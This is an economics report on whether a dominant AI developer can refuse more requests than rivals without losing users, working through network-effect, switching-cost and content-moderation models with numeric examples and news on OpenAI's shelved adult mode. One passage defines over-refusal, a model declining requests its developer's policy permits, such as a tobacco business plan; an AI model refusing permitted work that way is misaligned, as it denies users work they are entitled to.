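# Can a dominant AI developer refuse more than its rivals and keep its users? Network effects, switching costs and refusal policies

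## The question, and the economics it rests on

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude decline some requests. Each developer decides which, so one assistant will often write what another will not. Suppose the developer with the most users is considering refusing a class of requests, such as erotic fiction, that a rival accepts. The refusal may prevent some harm. It may also send users to the rival, and if they make the same requests there, the developer will have lost business and prevented very little harm.

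Social network owners faced this problem earlier when deciding how strictly to police posts. *Misinformation Regulation in the Presence of Competition between Social Media Platforms* (Sasaki and Langbort, 2024) describes how a popular platform that starts to enforce rules may lose users to a laxer one, and how the rules are futile if the harmful activity continues there. In this report, leakage means this second problem, where refused activity moves to another provider instead of stopping. The paper's model also gives conditions under which a dominant platform can be strict and keep all its users, because users want to be where other users are. It is far from clear that an AI developer has the same protection. But if a developer says competition rules out a stricter policy, outsiders can check that claim against evidence.

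OpenAI recently had to decide whether to drop a refusal it already had. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an "adult mode" that would allow erotic content in ChatGPT. The company delayed the feature twice and in March 2026 shelved it indefinitely after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). OpenAI said it first wanted to research the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). TechSpot thought the investors had good cause to worry and pointed to Grok, a laxer assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok users had flooded X with "undressing" images, some of them of minors, and xAI then faced legal threats and bans in some regions. Crítica's *ChatGPT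 avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported from Brazil that adult mode still had no launch date in September 2026. Competition was one of several pressures on OpenAI, and in this case it did not prevail.

### What a refusal policy covers

A refusal policy is a developer's rules for which requests its models decline, in whole or in part. When two providers compete, this report calls the one that refuses more "strict" and the other "lax". The labels apply to one class of requests at a time, since a company can be strict about sex and lax about politics.

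OpenAI sets out its rules in several places. Its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, separates hard rules, which no user can override, from defaults, which users can change. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) gives examples: a hard rule bars the model from helping to make a bomb, while the model avoids abuse by default but should generally write a comic "roast" for a user who asks for one. Separate usage policies tell people what they may do with the product, and OpenAI monitors use and enforces them. In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17, and in August 2026 it launched a teen version of ChatGPT with tighter limits on self-harm, violence, eating disorders, dangerous activities and explicit content (Elgan, 2026, *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*). A developer can therefore refuse a fifteen-year-old something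 it allows an adult without necessarily losing the adult as a user.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists three goals for such rules: to deploy models that empower developers and users, to prevent serious harm, and to maintain the company's "license to operate" by protecting it from legal and reputational harm. It concedes that these can conflict. The last goal is partly commercial, so safety and revenue are not always opposed. A refusal can drive away some customers while protecting the developer's business with others. Similarly, Sasaki and Langbort note that advertisers who care about "brand safety" may push a social network towards more oversight.

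Users respond to what a model does, which can differ from the written policy. A model over-refuses when it declines a request that its developer's policy allows. For example, OpenAI's Model Spec treats a business plan for a tobacco company as a legitimate request, so a model that declined to write one would be over-refusing. OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, partly because training lags behind the document and never covers every situation. Any count of users lost to "strictness" should therefore separate out those who left because of over-refusals, since those refusals added no safety that the developer wanted.

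### What ties users to a product

Network effects are the best-known tie. A product has them when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. The standard account goes back to Katz and Shapiro's *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985), which distinguishes several sources. In a direct network effect, users benefit from one another's presence, as when a telephone becomes more useful because more households have one. In an indirect network effect, they benefit from something else that a large user base attracts. For example, studios write more games for a console that has more owners. Katz and Shapiro also mention cars, where early buyers of a foreign brand had few mechanics to service them.

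Data feedback, in which a provider improves its product by learning from users' activity, resembles a network effect but works differently. *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) distinguishes learning across users from learning within one user. A navigation app learns across users when it detects a traffic jam from the phones of drivers stuck in it, which helps everyone behind them. If a music service works out a listener's taste from that listener's own choices, it is learning within one user, and nobody else need benefit. Hagiu and Wright's companion article for policymakers, *Data-enabled learning*, argues that learning from data does not necessarily create a network effect, and that when it does, the effect is usually weaker than an ordinary network effect and locks users in less.

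A switching cost is what a user loses in money, time, stored context or habit by moving to another provider. Klemperer's examples in *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (2005) include the nuisance of closing one bank account and opening another, the hours it takes to learn a new software package, and frequent-flyer points that are worth nothing on a different airline. In each case the customer has made an investment specific to one seller and would have to make it again elsewhere. Learning within a user also creates a switching cost, because a new music service has no data on the listener's tastes.

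*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) distinguishes switching costs, which arise when a buyer wants his own purchases to be compatible with one another, from network effects, which arise when he wants to be compatible with other people. The difference matters to a rival because it can overcome switching costs one customer at a time, by importing old files or offering a free month, but to overcome a network effect it has to persuade a group of users to switch together.

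Users have two ways around these ties. One is multi-homing, which means using two or more competing providers at the same time, as when a household pays for two streaming services or a driver takes fares from two ride-hailing apps. The other is to use an open-weight model, an AI model whose parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download, run and alter. Its developer cannot stop someone with suitable hardware and some skill from making it answer requests that an ordinary assistant could refuse.

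### Why people stay on a network they like less

In a simple example, ten colleagues all use messaging service A, and a rival service, B, has equally good features. Each service is worth 5 points to a user for its features, plus 1 point for every colleague the user can reach on it. A then introduces a rule that all ten dislike, which reduces the value of its features to 2 points for each of them. If all ten moved to B together, each would get 5 + 9 = 14 points instead of the 2 + 9 = 11 they get on A.

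Yet nobody moves. The table shows the choice one colleague faces, depending on how many of the other nine have already moved to B.

| Colleagues already on B | Value of staying on A | Value of moving to B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 6 |
| 2 | 9 | 7 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 7 | 9 |
| 9 | 2 | 14 |

The first user to leave loses 6 points, the second 4 and the third 2. The fourth breaks even, and everyone after that gains by leaving. If the first three could count on the rest to follow, they would leave at once. Otherwise each waits for the others, and A keeps all ten users even though they would be better off moving together. Even under a much harsher rule, no one would leave alone as long as each user lost less than 9 points from it, the full value of the contacts.

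Katz and Shapiro built this dependence on expectations into their model. A consumer's willingness to pay is a basic valuation plus a term that rises with the expected size of the network, and in equilibrium the expectations must come true. Several outcomes can satisfy that condition. If consumers expect one firm to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and it does dominate. Farrell and Klemperer use the term "collective switching costs" for cases where early users' choices bind later users in this way. Klemperer adds that users may even settle on the worse product, because each expects the others to choose a firm that succeeded in the past.

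The protection depends on people on A being unable to message people on B. If they could, as customers of different email providers can, the first colleague to leave would keep all nine contacts and gain 3 points. In line with this, Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks tend to oppose compatibility, while small firms tend to favour it.

There is experimental evidence that users are caught like this. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) offered more than 1,000 students at American colleges money to deactivate their social media accounts for four weeks. Users wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram while everyone else stayed. The price fell to $40 and $36 when all the participating students at their university would also be asked to deactivate. The average user was willing to pay $28 to have everyone,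 themselves included, leave TikTok, and $10 for the same on Instagram.

The fall from $59 to $40 corresponds to the ten colleagues, since an account is worth less when one's friends are absent. That loss does not by itself explain the change of sign, which Bursztyn and colleagues attribute to the discomfort of being off the platform while others are on it, chiefly the fear of missing out. When they ran the same procedure with map apps, where that discomfort is presumably slight, users placed a positive value on the product's existence. Students and TikTok are a favourable case for finding a trap, so the dollar figures should not be generalised far. The pattern matters more for AI, because someone who uses an assistant to check a tax form leaves no friends behind by trying another one. For that person the 9 points in the example are zero, and any reason to stay must be something other than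 the presence of friends.

### Closing an account, moving a request, never joining

"Losing users" can refer to three events, which have different causes and show up differently in the data. People arguing about strict policies often treat them as one.

A user may close the account or stop using it. The social network models describe this loss, in which the user gives up everything the strict provider offers because of what it refuses. Someone who makes a hundred requests a month and has two refused would have to care a good deal about those two to leave.

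A much smaller step is to keep the account and take the two refused requests elsewhere. The number of users does not change and activity falls by two per cent, but leakage is complete because the lax provider fulfils everything the strict one refused. Sasaki and Langbort observe that if users can multi-home, a dominant platform could enforce any rule without risk to its user base, although people with limited time to divide between sites may behave much as if they had to choose one. The same qualification applies to assistants, since a user who opens a second app for the two refused requests may like it and use it for the next thirty.

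Finally, a person who has never used the strict provider may pick the lax one from the start. No account closes and no existing user's activity falls, so the loss appears only as slower growth. New users also have no history to abandon, which is why Farrell and Klemperer find that switching costs can even encourage small entrants that target only new customers. ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years, while Facebook took eight and a half, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. Losing new users would be a minor matter in a mature market, but a product that has grown this fast owes much of its position to people who recently had no assistant.

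The usual headline numbers combine these events. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reported that in June 2026 ChatGPT still had more than a billion monthly users, but its market share had dropped below 50 per cent for the first time, and consumers were increasingly choosing Gemini. Market share can fall without anyone closing an account, if rivals attract new users or if people add a second assistant. The figure alone also doesn't link the fall to refusals. Price, quality or a place on the phone's home screen could also explain it.

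### What a judgement needs

A rough inequality keeps the pieces in order. An existing user has reason to leave the strict provider altogether when

*c* + *g* > *n* + *s*

where *c* is what the refusals cost that user, *g* is the rival's advantage in quality and price (negative if the rival is worse), *n* is the network benefit that the user would lose by leaving, and *s* is the switching cost. In the example of the ten colleagues *c* was 3, *n* was 9, and the other two were zero. For a newcomer *s* disappears. For a user who moves only the refused requests, *n* and *s* both shrink to almost nothing, because that user gives up neither the contacts nor the stored history. The same policy can therefore leave the number of accounts untouched and still leak badly.

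To put numbers into it, a policymaker or a sceptical outsider needs to know:

- **Whom the rule drives away and whom it attracts.** The cost *c* varies from person to person, and for some it is negative: a parent or a corporate buyer may prefer an assistant that refuses more.
- **The strength of network effects.** This includes data feedback, to the extent that a loss of users would make the product worse for those who remain.
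- **Switching costs**, together with the share of users who already keep a second assistant and so have paid most of them.
- **The cost of a refusal to the person who meets one.** It depends on how often refusals occur, how much the request mattered, and whether the model offered anything useful instead.
- **The quality of the alternatives.** A lax rival with a poor model is a small threat. The comparison has to include open-weight models, whose users can remove refusals themselves.

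## Find the strictest rule a dominant platform can sustain

Sasaki and Langbort model a popular platform, A, that limits how often a news source may mislead its users, and a rival, B, that sets no limit. They solve for the strictest sustainable rule, which is the tightest limit A can enforce without losing users to B. The model concerns misinformation on social networks, so its answer does not apply directly to AI developers. But it is simple enough to solve by hand, and doing so shows which of A's protections against losing users depend on those users' friends.

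### A source that lies, and users who know it

Everyone starts on platform A. The news source, such as a well-known influencer, moves first and chooses a platform and a level of deceit. The users, who are linked as friends, then decide whether to follow.

Each news item has a surprising version and an ordinary version. The surprising version is true with probability *μ*, which is 0.2 in the paper's examples, but the source wants users to believe it every time. The source always reports the surprising version when it is true, and reports it with probability *β* when it is false. *β* is the level of deceit, so a source with *β* = 0 never lies.

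Users know *β* from the source's record, but cannot tell whether a particular story is false. A user gains 0.7 points for correctly believing a surprising story, 0.3 for correctly assuming the ordinary version, and nothing for being wrong. A surprising story is therefore worth believing if it is at least 30 per cent likely to be true. This threshold is *t* (the paper's *c*). Without any news, the surprising version is only 20 per cent likely to be true, so users assume the ordinary one.

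The source can therefore lie until its surprising reports are true just 30 per cent of the time. Beyond that, users ignore it. The limit is

*β*′ = *μ*(1 − *t*) / ((1 − *μ*)*t*) = 0.14 / 0.24 ≈ 0.58

Out of 100 news items, 20 are truly surprising. The source reports all 20 as surprising, along with about 47 of the other 80. Users believe all of these reports, about 67 in total, of which 20 are true.

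People can go on believing a source they know to be lying. The idea comes from Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), in which a prosecutor faces a judge who knows that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor designs an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. The judge knows how the investigation works but convicts everyone it incriminates, because they are as likely to be guilty as innocent, which is just enough to convict. As a result, the judge convicts 60 per cent of defendants.

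### What users weigh when the source leaves

A user's utility on a platform is the number of friends there times the quality of each interaction, plus the value of the news. Let *a* be the quality of an interaction on A and *b* the quality on B. All friends count equally. News passes from friend to friend within one platform, and at each step it gets through with probability *p*. For a user *k* steps beyond the first listener, following the source adds

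*p*^*k* × (0.14 − 0.24*β*)

to what the user would have without it. An honest source is worth 0.14 to the nearest user. At the maximum deceit of 0.58 it is worth nothing to anyone, because the lies cancel out the benefit of the true stories. Users therefore gain from a rule that makes the source more honest. They have no reason to leave A because of the rule itself, and leave only if the source does and they prefer to go with it.

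If the source moves to B, users reconsider in rounds. In each round, every user chooses the platform that is better for them, given where their friends were in the previous round. This process comes from the literature on how new technologies spread, particularly Morris's *Contagion* (2000), which studies when a behaviour adopted by a few people can reach a whole population. Sasaki and Langbort prove that once the source has moved, users switch only from A to B, and that on any finite network the switching eventually stops. Users never look ahead, so they can get stuck on A as the ten colleagues did.

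### The rule the source will just accept

The source wants as many people as possible to believe the surprising version. If it stays on A, all the users stay too, and a story reaches *L* of them on average. With deceit *β*, an average of *L*(*μ* + (1 − *μ*)*β*) users then believe the surprising version.

On B the source can lie as much as it likes, but fewer users follow a source that lies more. Let *R* be the largest number it can persuade there after balancing the two. A now bans any source with deceit above *ρ*. The source complies if it persuades at least *R* users by doing so, and the tightest rule for which this holds is

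*ρ* = (*R*/*L* − *μ*) / (1 − *μ*)

A lower *ρ* is a stricter rule. This formula is the main case of the paper's Proposition 2, which also covers two extremes. If the source would persuade more people on A by never lying than it could ever persuade on B, then A can enforce any rule, including complete honesty. If the source could persuade as many people on B as it does on A when A has no rule, then any rule that reduced its deceit would drive it away from A.

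### A worked example

Suppose the users stand in an endless line, each friends with the people next to them, and the source speaks to the first. The paper sets *p* at 0.9 and the advantage of interactions on A, *a* − *b*, at 0.01. On average a story reaches 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 users, so *L* is 10.

With no rule, the source stays on A, lies as much as users will tolerate (0.58) and persuades 6.67 of the ten.

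On B the source has to win people over one at a time. A user deciding whether to follow has one friend who has just left and one who is still on A, so their influences cancel out and the user loses only the quality gap of 0.01 by moving. If the source chooses a deceit of 0.40, its news is worth 0.044 to the first user, 0.0100 to the fifteenth and 0.0090 to the sixteenth, so fifteen users follow and the sixteenth stays. A story then reaches 7.94 users on average and persuades 4.14 of them, which is the most the source can achieve. It would have to cut its deceit to 0.38 to bring a sixteenth user along, and would then persuade 4.11. With only fourteen users it could raise its deceit to 0.42, but would persuade 4.13.

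So *R* is 4.14, and the strictest sustainable rule is (0.414 − 0.2) / 0.8 ≈ 0.27. A can cut the source's deceit by more than half and keep everyone. If it sets the rule at 0.2, it loses the source and the fifteen nearest users.

| | Deceit | Users reached per story | Users persuaded | Users who believe something false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.58 | 10 | 6.67 | 4.67 |
| Strictest sustainable rule | 0.27 | 10 | 4.14 | 2.14 |
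| Any stricter rule | 0.40 | 7.94 | 4.14 | 2.55 |

The last column, which is relevant to leakage, shows that a rule that is too strict still cuts false beliefs by almost half in this example. A platform that overshoots therefore mainly hurts itself. The source has to be more honest on B than it was on A, because its followers are putting up with a worse platform to hear it. The sustainable rule cuts false beliefs further, and Sasaki and Langbort describe such a rule in their October 2023 slides as the best one for both society and the platform.

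The result is sensitive to the quality gap. The same formula gives these values for other gaps:

| Quality gap (*a* − *b*) | Strictest sustainable rule | Users lost if A goes further |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | all |
| 0.005 | 0.35 | 18 |
| 0.01 | 0.27 | 15 |
| 0.02 | 0.16 | 11 |
| 0.03 | 0.08 | 10 |
| 0.04 | 0.03 | 8 |
| 0.0453 or more | any rule holds | 0 |

A gap of 0.0453 is about a third of 0.14, the value of a perfectly honest source to its nearest user. If the gap were above 0.14, nobody would follow even a perfectly honest source. A platform needs a much smaller gap than that, because moving stops being worthwhile for the source while some users would still follow it if it were honest enough. To attract anyone across a gap of 0.05, the source would have to be so honest that it might as well obey A's rule and keep the larger audience.

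### Tight communities and news that travels

An endless line is close to the worst case for the platform, because its users have few friends and those friends give them no net reason to stay. If each person in the line also has one extra friend who knows nobody else, a user thinking of following the source to B has one friend there and two on A. The condition under which A can enforce every rule then changes from *a* − *b* ≥ 0.0453 to 2*a* − *b* ≥ 0.0453. If the two platforms are equally good, A cannot sustain any rule on the plain line, but with the extra friends it can enforce every rule as long as an interaction is worth at least 0.0453. A's only protection in that case is that everyone started there.

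A tight community protects the platform in the same way. If the platforms are equally good and news is left aside, a user moves once half of their friends have moved. A group in which everyone has more than half of their friends inside the group will therefore never start to leave. Sasaki and Langbort call such a group a blocking cluster. A valuable enough news source can still lead the first member to leave, but in a large, close group that member has many friends to lose.

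Sasaki and Langbort tested this on a chain of three communities of 30 users each, with the source in the first. They varied the share of pairs in the middle community who were friends. If *p* is 0.9 and interactions on B are worth nothing, their formula implies that A can enforce any rule as long as an interaction on A is worth at least 0.0064 when half of those pairs are friends, 0.0043 when three-quarters are, and 0.0041 when all are. The threshold barely falls between three-quarters and all because the third community is then the one limiting what A can enforce. The formulas make simplifying assumptions, such as that a community moves as a whole, but they fitted simulations on 50 random networks without those assumptions.

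A community's position matters as well as its tightness. When news spreads poorly, most of the audience is close to the source, so the platform mainly needs the source's own community to stay. In a network of four communities with *p* at 0.2, an interaction must be worth about 0.0017 if the source is in a community of 20, but only about 0.0007 if it is in one of 50.

News that spreads widely also helps the platform. Users far from the source hear too few of its stories to make switching platforms worthwhile, so a source that leaves loses that part of its audience. On the line, the first user makes up 70 per cent of the expected audience when *p* is 0.3 and only 10 per cent when it is 0.9. As that share shrinks, the quality gap at which any rule holds falls from 0.114 when *p* is 0.3 to 0.064 at 0.6 and 0.045 at 0.9. Sasaki and Langbort's earlier paper, *A Model of Information Regulation in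 the Presence of Competition* (2022), likewise lists having many users far from the influencer among the conditions that let a popular platform be strict.

The effect is strongest when each user passes news on to several others. If each has two new contacts and *p* is above one half, the audience grows at every step. In an infinite network, the source could then reach infinitely many people on A but only finitely many on B, so it would accept any rule on A, even if B were somewhat better. In a finite network, the source has a limited number of distant users to lose, so it would not accept every rule. But a platform still has more power over sources whose audience lies mostly beyond their immediate circle.

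### Loyal followers near the source

So far all users have had the same threshold for belief. Sasaki and Langbort also study "sympathizers", who get more out of a surprising story that turns out to be true and so believe it more readily. A sympathizer with a threshold of 0.21 keeps trusting a source until its deceit reaches 0.94, compared with 0.375 for a sceptic with a threshold of 0.4.

Suppose the three users nearest the source are sympathizers and everyone further along the line is a sceptic. If *p* is 0.3, those three are almost the whole audience, and they will follow the source to B even if it lies a good deal. The platform then needs a quality gap of 0.14 to enforce any rule, up from 0.114 when all users had a threshold of 0.3. If *p* is 0.9, most of the audience are distant sceptics, and the source would have to become much more honest to get them to follow it. The required gap therefore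 falls from 0.045 to 0.036.

This suggests that a platform will find it hardest to discipline a source with a small, devoted following whose stories rarely spread beyond that group. The source's small reach also limits the harm it can do, although Sasaki and Langbort do not weigh harm by reach.

### Do more rivals make strictness easier?

Real platforms usually have several competitors. Sasaki and Langbort argue that this helps the dominant platform, because if departing users scatter over many alternatives, none gains enough users to become attractive. They therefore treat their two-platform model as the dominant platform's worst case.

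The argument holds for the ten colleagues choosing a messaging service. Once three had moved to service B, a fourth would get 8 points on either service and so was indifferent. If the three had instead moved to three different rivals, the fourth would still get 8 points on A but only 6 on any rival, and would stay.

Without network effects, more rivals make a strict policy harder to sustain. Someone who uses a product alone needs only one better alternative, whether or not other departing users choose it too. If each rival independently suits 10 per cent of users better than the strict provider does, then 10 per cent of users have a better option when there is one rival, and 41 per cent do when there are five. A crowded market therefore helps a strict AI developer only if its product has network effects like those of a social network.

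### Users with an account on both platforms

The model also assumes that each user is on one platform at a time. With multi-homing, A could enforce any rule without losing accounts, but Sasaki and Langbort's slides describe the source moving to B, returning to its maximum deceit, and the quality of information getting worse despite the strict rule. In the worked example, the source had to limit its lies to 0.40 on B because its followers were giving something up to join it. If they can open a second account without giving anything up, deceit returns to 0.58. Once everyone has an account on B, the source again misleads 4.67 users per story, exactly as if there were no rule, so leakage is complete.

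But A has probably lost some of its users' time. *Content Moderation and the Formation of Online Communities* (2023), another model of competing platforms, assumes that each user can take in only a limited amount of content. According to the paper, the platforms would not really be competing without such a limit, and each could set its rules independently. Sasaki and Langbort concede that if users' capacity is limited, they may in effect again be choosing a single platform.

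The time users spend on a social network matters to the company because it sells advertising. Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues (2026), in *Addictive Platform Design*, note that platforms show more advertisements when users stay longer, and that advertising brought in almost 97 per cent of Meta's revenue in the last quarter of 2024. Such a company would be in serious trouble if every user kept an account but spent half as long there. How much a drop in use matters to an AI developer depends on how it charges. A developer that charges for each request loses revenue whenever a user takes a request elsewhere, while one that charges a flat monthly fee loses no revenue until the subscriber cancels, and even saves the cost of answering.

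Most academics who joined Bluesky, a newer rival to Twitter (now called X), kept their old accounts. Quelle, Denker and colleagues (2025), in *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration*, followed 276,431 academics on Twitter and found that 18 per cent had joined Bluesky by December 2024. Only 18.6 per cent of those who joined had deleted their X accounts by early 2025, compared with 11.5 per cent of those who had not joined.

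The academics also moved differently from the users in the model. In the model, users with many friends on A are the hardest to dislodge because they wait until enough of those friends have gone. In the study, academics with the most followers and the most central positions on X were more likely to join Bluesky. Quelle and colleagues classified each move by its apparent trigger and attributed 64 per cent to a process in which each departing contact independently raises the chance of joining. Only 4 per cent seemed to need reinforcement from several contacts. Most of the rest followed outside events such as the American election of November 2024. Quelle and colleagues explain this pattern by how easy it is to try Bluesky while staying on X, so users don't need to coordinate.

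I would not rely heavily on those percentages, because they come from a classifier trained on simulated migrations, and academics have unusual reasons to protect a public profile. Discontent with how X was run, rather than strict rules, also seems to have driven much of the migration. But the number of surviving accounts does not depend on the classifier. It suggests that a dominant network can keep most of its accounts while a rival grows large enough to be useful.

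### From a news source to a refused request

Sasaki and Langbort's rule restrains a third party and gives the users who stay with that party better news, whereas a refusal policy restrains the users themselves. A user who is refused erotic fiction loses something they wanted, whether or not anyone else leaves. The model has no term for this loss, so it overestimates how much a developer can refuse and still keep its users. Sasaki and Langbort also deliberately left out advertisers and others who favour strict rules, because including them could only make such rules easier to sustain.

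An assistant, by contrast, has no influencer who can take fifteen users along when leaving, so each refused user decides alone whether to leave. Sasaki and Langbort assume that users are committed to one source, and acknowledge that if other sources were good substitutes, users could stay on A and listen to those instead.

Part of the result carries over to a product without network effects. On the plain line, the effects of friends cancelled out, so the quality gap of 0.01 worked like any other fixed disadvantage of leaving. A more capable model, a lower price or a stored history that the user would have to rebuild could have the same effect. An AI developer with advantages of this kind has some room to be strict even if its users don't know each other. It does not get the extra protection that tight communities provided, because that protection came entirely from friends who stayed behind.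 A developer with no advantage is in the position shown in the first row of the table of quality gaps, where no rule holds.

The model's standard of success is also more demanding than a business needs. A rule counts as sustainable only if nobody leaves because of it, and in the example a rule slightly below 0.27 fails because fifteen users out of an endless line leave A. A company with a billion users would hardly notice losing fifteen. It could reasonably choose a rule stricter than the strictest sustainable one if it lost few users, or if the rule attracted others to replace those who left.

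## Ask whom a rule drives away and whom it attracts

Sasaki and Langbort assume that every user starts on the dominant platform, so a rule there can drive users away but can't attract new ones. Other researchers let users differ in what they like to read and post. In some of their models, a platform can ban a group of people and gain more users than it bans, because others prefer the platform without them. Whether this happens depends on what users dislike about one another's posts and on who pays the platform.

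### Banning a few people to keep the rest

*Content Moderation and the Formation of Online Communities* places each user's posts at one point on a line, which might run from left to right in politics or from easy to hard in a forum for chess problems. Each user enjoys posts from some stretch of the line and stays on a platform as long as a large enough share of what they read there comes from that stretch. The platform bans anyone who posts outside a permitted range. Everyone else then joins, stays or leaves, one person at a time.

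The simplest argument for strictness involves a troll, someone who will stay anywhere but whose posts nobody else can stand. If a troll is the first to join an empty platform, the next visitor finds only the troll's posts and leaves, and so does everyone after that. If the platform bans the troll, the whole population may join. A large platform is much less fragile. If it has 901 like-minded users who each insist on enjoying 90 per cent of what they read, it would take more than 100 trolls to drive any of them away.

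Demanding users are easier to keep together than tolerant ones. If everyone insists on enjoying at least 90 per cent of what they read, some rule can always keep at least 80 per cent of the largest group that could coexist. If they insist on only 60 per cent, the guarantee drops to 20 per cent, and at 50 per cent or below there is no guarantee. Tolerant users may join a group that dislikes their posts and start a chain of departures.

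When a rival platform opens and both platforms have more posts than a user has time to read, the user picks the one with the larger share of enjoyable posts. A platform with too few posts to fill the user's time is less attractive.

The paper gives an example in which a sensible-looking ban ruins a dominant platform, A. In a version with 1,000 people, each person can read the posts of 50 others and stays only if they enjoy at least half of those posts. There are 100 purists, 400 mild posters, 450 bold ones and 50 extreme ones. The purists enjoy only posts by other purists and mild posters. The mild and bold posters enjoy everyone's posts except the purists'.

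If A admits everyone, the purists like slightly less than half of what they read, so they leave and A keeps 900 users. If A bans the extreme group, the purists stay and A has 950. But the 50 banned users can then join B, a new platform with no rules. The bold users enjoy everything on B and only 89 per cent of what they read on A, so they move. The mild users then follow for the same reason, and A is left with the 100 purists. A would have kept more users by banning nobody and letting the purists go. A newcomer with stricter rules could have attracted the purists, but nobody else would have followed, because nobody else likes what the purists write.

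The ban backfired because it gave B people whom A's other users wanted to read. A's size would have protected it if users had wanted to read more people. By the paper's formula, if each person could read 64 others instead of 50, B would be too small to attract any of A's 950 users.

In another of the paper's examples, nearly all of A's users belong to a core who want to read almost nobody but one another. Three people on each side of the core will read anything. A can ban any of these six without losing anyone else, because the core has no interest in reading them. It could even ban only the three on the left, which would shift the range of permitted opinion to the right. To predict the effect of a ban, then, a platform needs to know whether its remaining users would miss the people it bans.

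### Who pays for the platform

In that model, the platform aims only to maximise its number of users. *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology* (Liu, Yildirim and Zhang, 2021) compares a platform that earns money from advertisers with one that charges a subscription. The paper's model has no rival platform, so unhappy users can only stay away.

Users are spread evenly from 0, the mildest, to 1, the most extreme. Everyone gets a basic value *v* from reading, minus a penalty for each post more extreme than their own. A user at point *x* also gets *αx* from posting, so extreme users enjoy posting most. If the platform removes everything more extreme than a limit *y*, users above the limit leave. A user below it gets

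*αx* + *v* − (*y*² − *x*²)/2

and joins if this is at least the subscription price, which is zero on a platform that lives on advertising. The table solves the model for *v* = 0.18.

| Enjoyment of posting (*α*) | Source of revenue | Most profitable limit | Users who join | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Advertising, if it had no rule | none | 0.62 to 1 | 38% |
| 0.2 | Advertising | 0.60 | 0 to 0.60 | 60% |
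| 0.2 | Subscription | 0.35 | 0 to 0.35 | 35% |
| 0.8 | Advertising | none | 0.33 to 1 | 67% |
| 0.8 | Subscription | none | 0.69 to 1 | 31% |

When users get little out of posting, an unmoderated platform attracts only the most extreme 38 per cent of them. If it bans the most extreme 40 per cent, it attracts all of the other 60 per cent. A platform that earns the same advertising revenue from every user bans no more than that, but one that charges a subscription bans more, because it can charge the remaining users more as extreme posts decrease.

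When users love posting, neither platform removes anything. The subscription platform then ends up with the more extreme community, because it sets a price that only the keenest posters will pay. The advertising platform stops removing posts when *α* reaches the square root of 2*v*, which is 0.6 here. Liu and colleagues conclude that moderation is profitable only if users care more about reading than posting.

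They also consider a platform that cannot reliably identify extreme posts and so removes some moderate ones by mistake. A subscription platform always gains from better detection technology, while an advertising platform may not. This is the closest any of these models comes to over-refusal. The result suggests that a company with paying subscribers has a direct financial reason to reduce such mistakes.

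### Advertisers and brand safety

Advertisers may care about more than audience size. The industry uses the term "brand safety" for keeping a brand away from content that could damage its image. From 2017 onwards, many large companies suspended their YouTube campaigns after finding their advertisements next to racist and extremist videos. YouTube responded by closing 400 channels and removing thousands of videos and comments. In 2022 GroupM, the world's biggest buyer of advertising space, classed Twitter as "high-risk" immediately after Elon Musk bought it.

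Madio and Quinn (2024), in *Content Moderation and Advertising in Social Media Platforms*, model a platform that chooses how much "unsafe" content to remove and what to charge advertisers. Removing more reassures advertisers, but it also changes the size of the audience they are paying to reach. If users enjoy the unsafe content, the platform has to weigh one effect against the other. It removes nothing if

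*λ* ≤ *rφ*

where *λ* is an advertiser's loss from appearing on a platform with no moderation, *r* is what the audience is worth to the advertiser, and *φ* is how much users enjoy the unsafe content. Above that point some moderation is profitable. If users dislike unsafe content, *φ* is negative and some moderation always pays.

A platform does not always become stricter as advertisers become more nervous. With the paper's illustrative values and cheap moderation, the platform removes 27 per cent of unsafe content when *λ* is 0.3, 52 per cent when it is 0.6 and all of it when it is 0.8. If moderation costs two and a half times as much, the figures are 10, 12 and 5 per cent. At the highest level of worry, winning the advertisers back would then cost the platform too much, so it largely stops trying.

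An early version of the paper, *User-generated content, strategic moderation, and advertising* (Madio and Quinn, 2020), models two equally good platforms competing for users who each choose one, while advertisers can use both. The easier it is for users to switch, the less both platforms moderate, however cheap moderation is. The model assumes that users dislike moderation, so relaxing the rules is always a way to attract them. Without that assumption, the result doesn't support a developer who says that competition rules out strict policies.

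The 2024 version drops that assumption, and the finding survives only under a condition. Fiercer competition reduces moderation if

*γλ*/2 > −*φ*

where *γ* is how much each advertisement annoys a user. This always holds if users like unsafe content. It also holds if they dislike it only slightly, because a cleaner platform attracts more advertisements, and those annoy users too. If they dislike unsafe content more than that, competition makes both platforms stricter.

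A mild dislike is enough. With *γ* at 0.5 and *λ* at 0.3, the turning point is at *φ* = −0.075, while the value of safe content in the paper's examples is 0.9. The effect of competition is also small in these examples. Halving the strength of users' preference for one platform over the other lowers the share of unsafe content removed from 4.2 to 3.8 per cent when *φ* is 0.05, and raises it from 5.7 to 6.2 per cent when *φ* is −0.2. The 2024 paper still warns of a possible race to the bottom, but a developer who cites such a race would first have to show that its users want what it refuses, or at least do not mind it much.

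### Stricter than society would want

In *Excessive Content Moderation*, Rendo (2025) questions whether a strict rule is a good thing even when the platform can sustain it. The paper models a mainstream platform funded by advertising and a fringe platform with no moderation. Users choose a platform and post according to their views. When the mainstream platform tightens its rules, it becomes safer for advertisers, but some users move to the fringe platform and take their extreme content with them.

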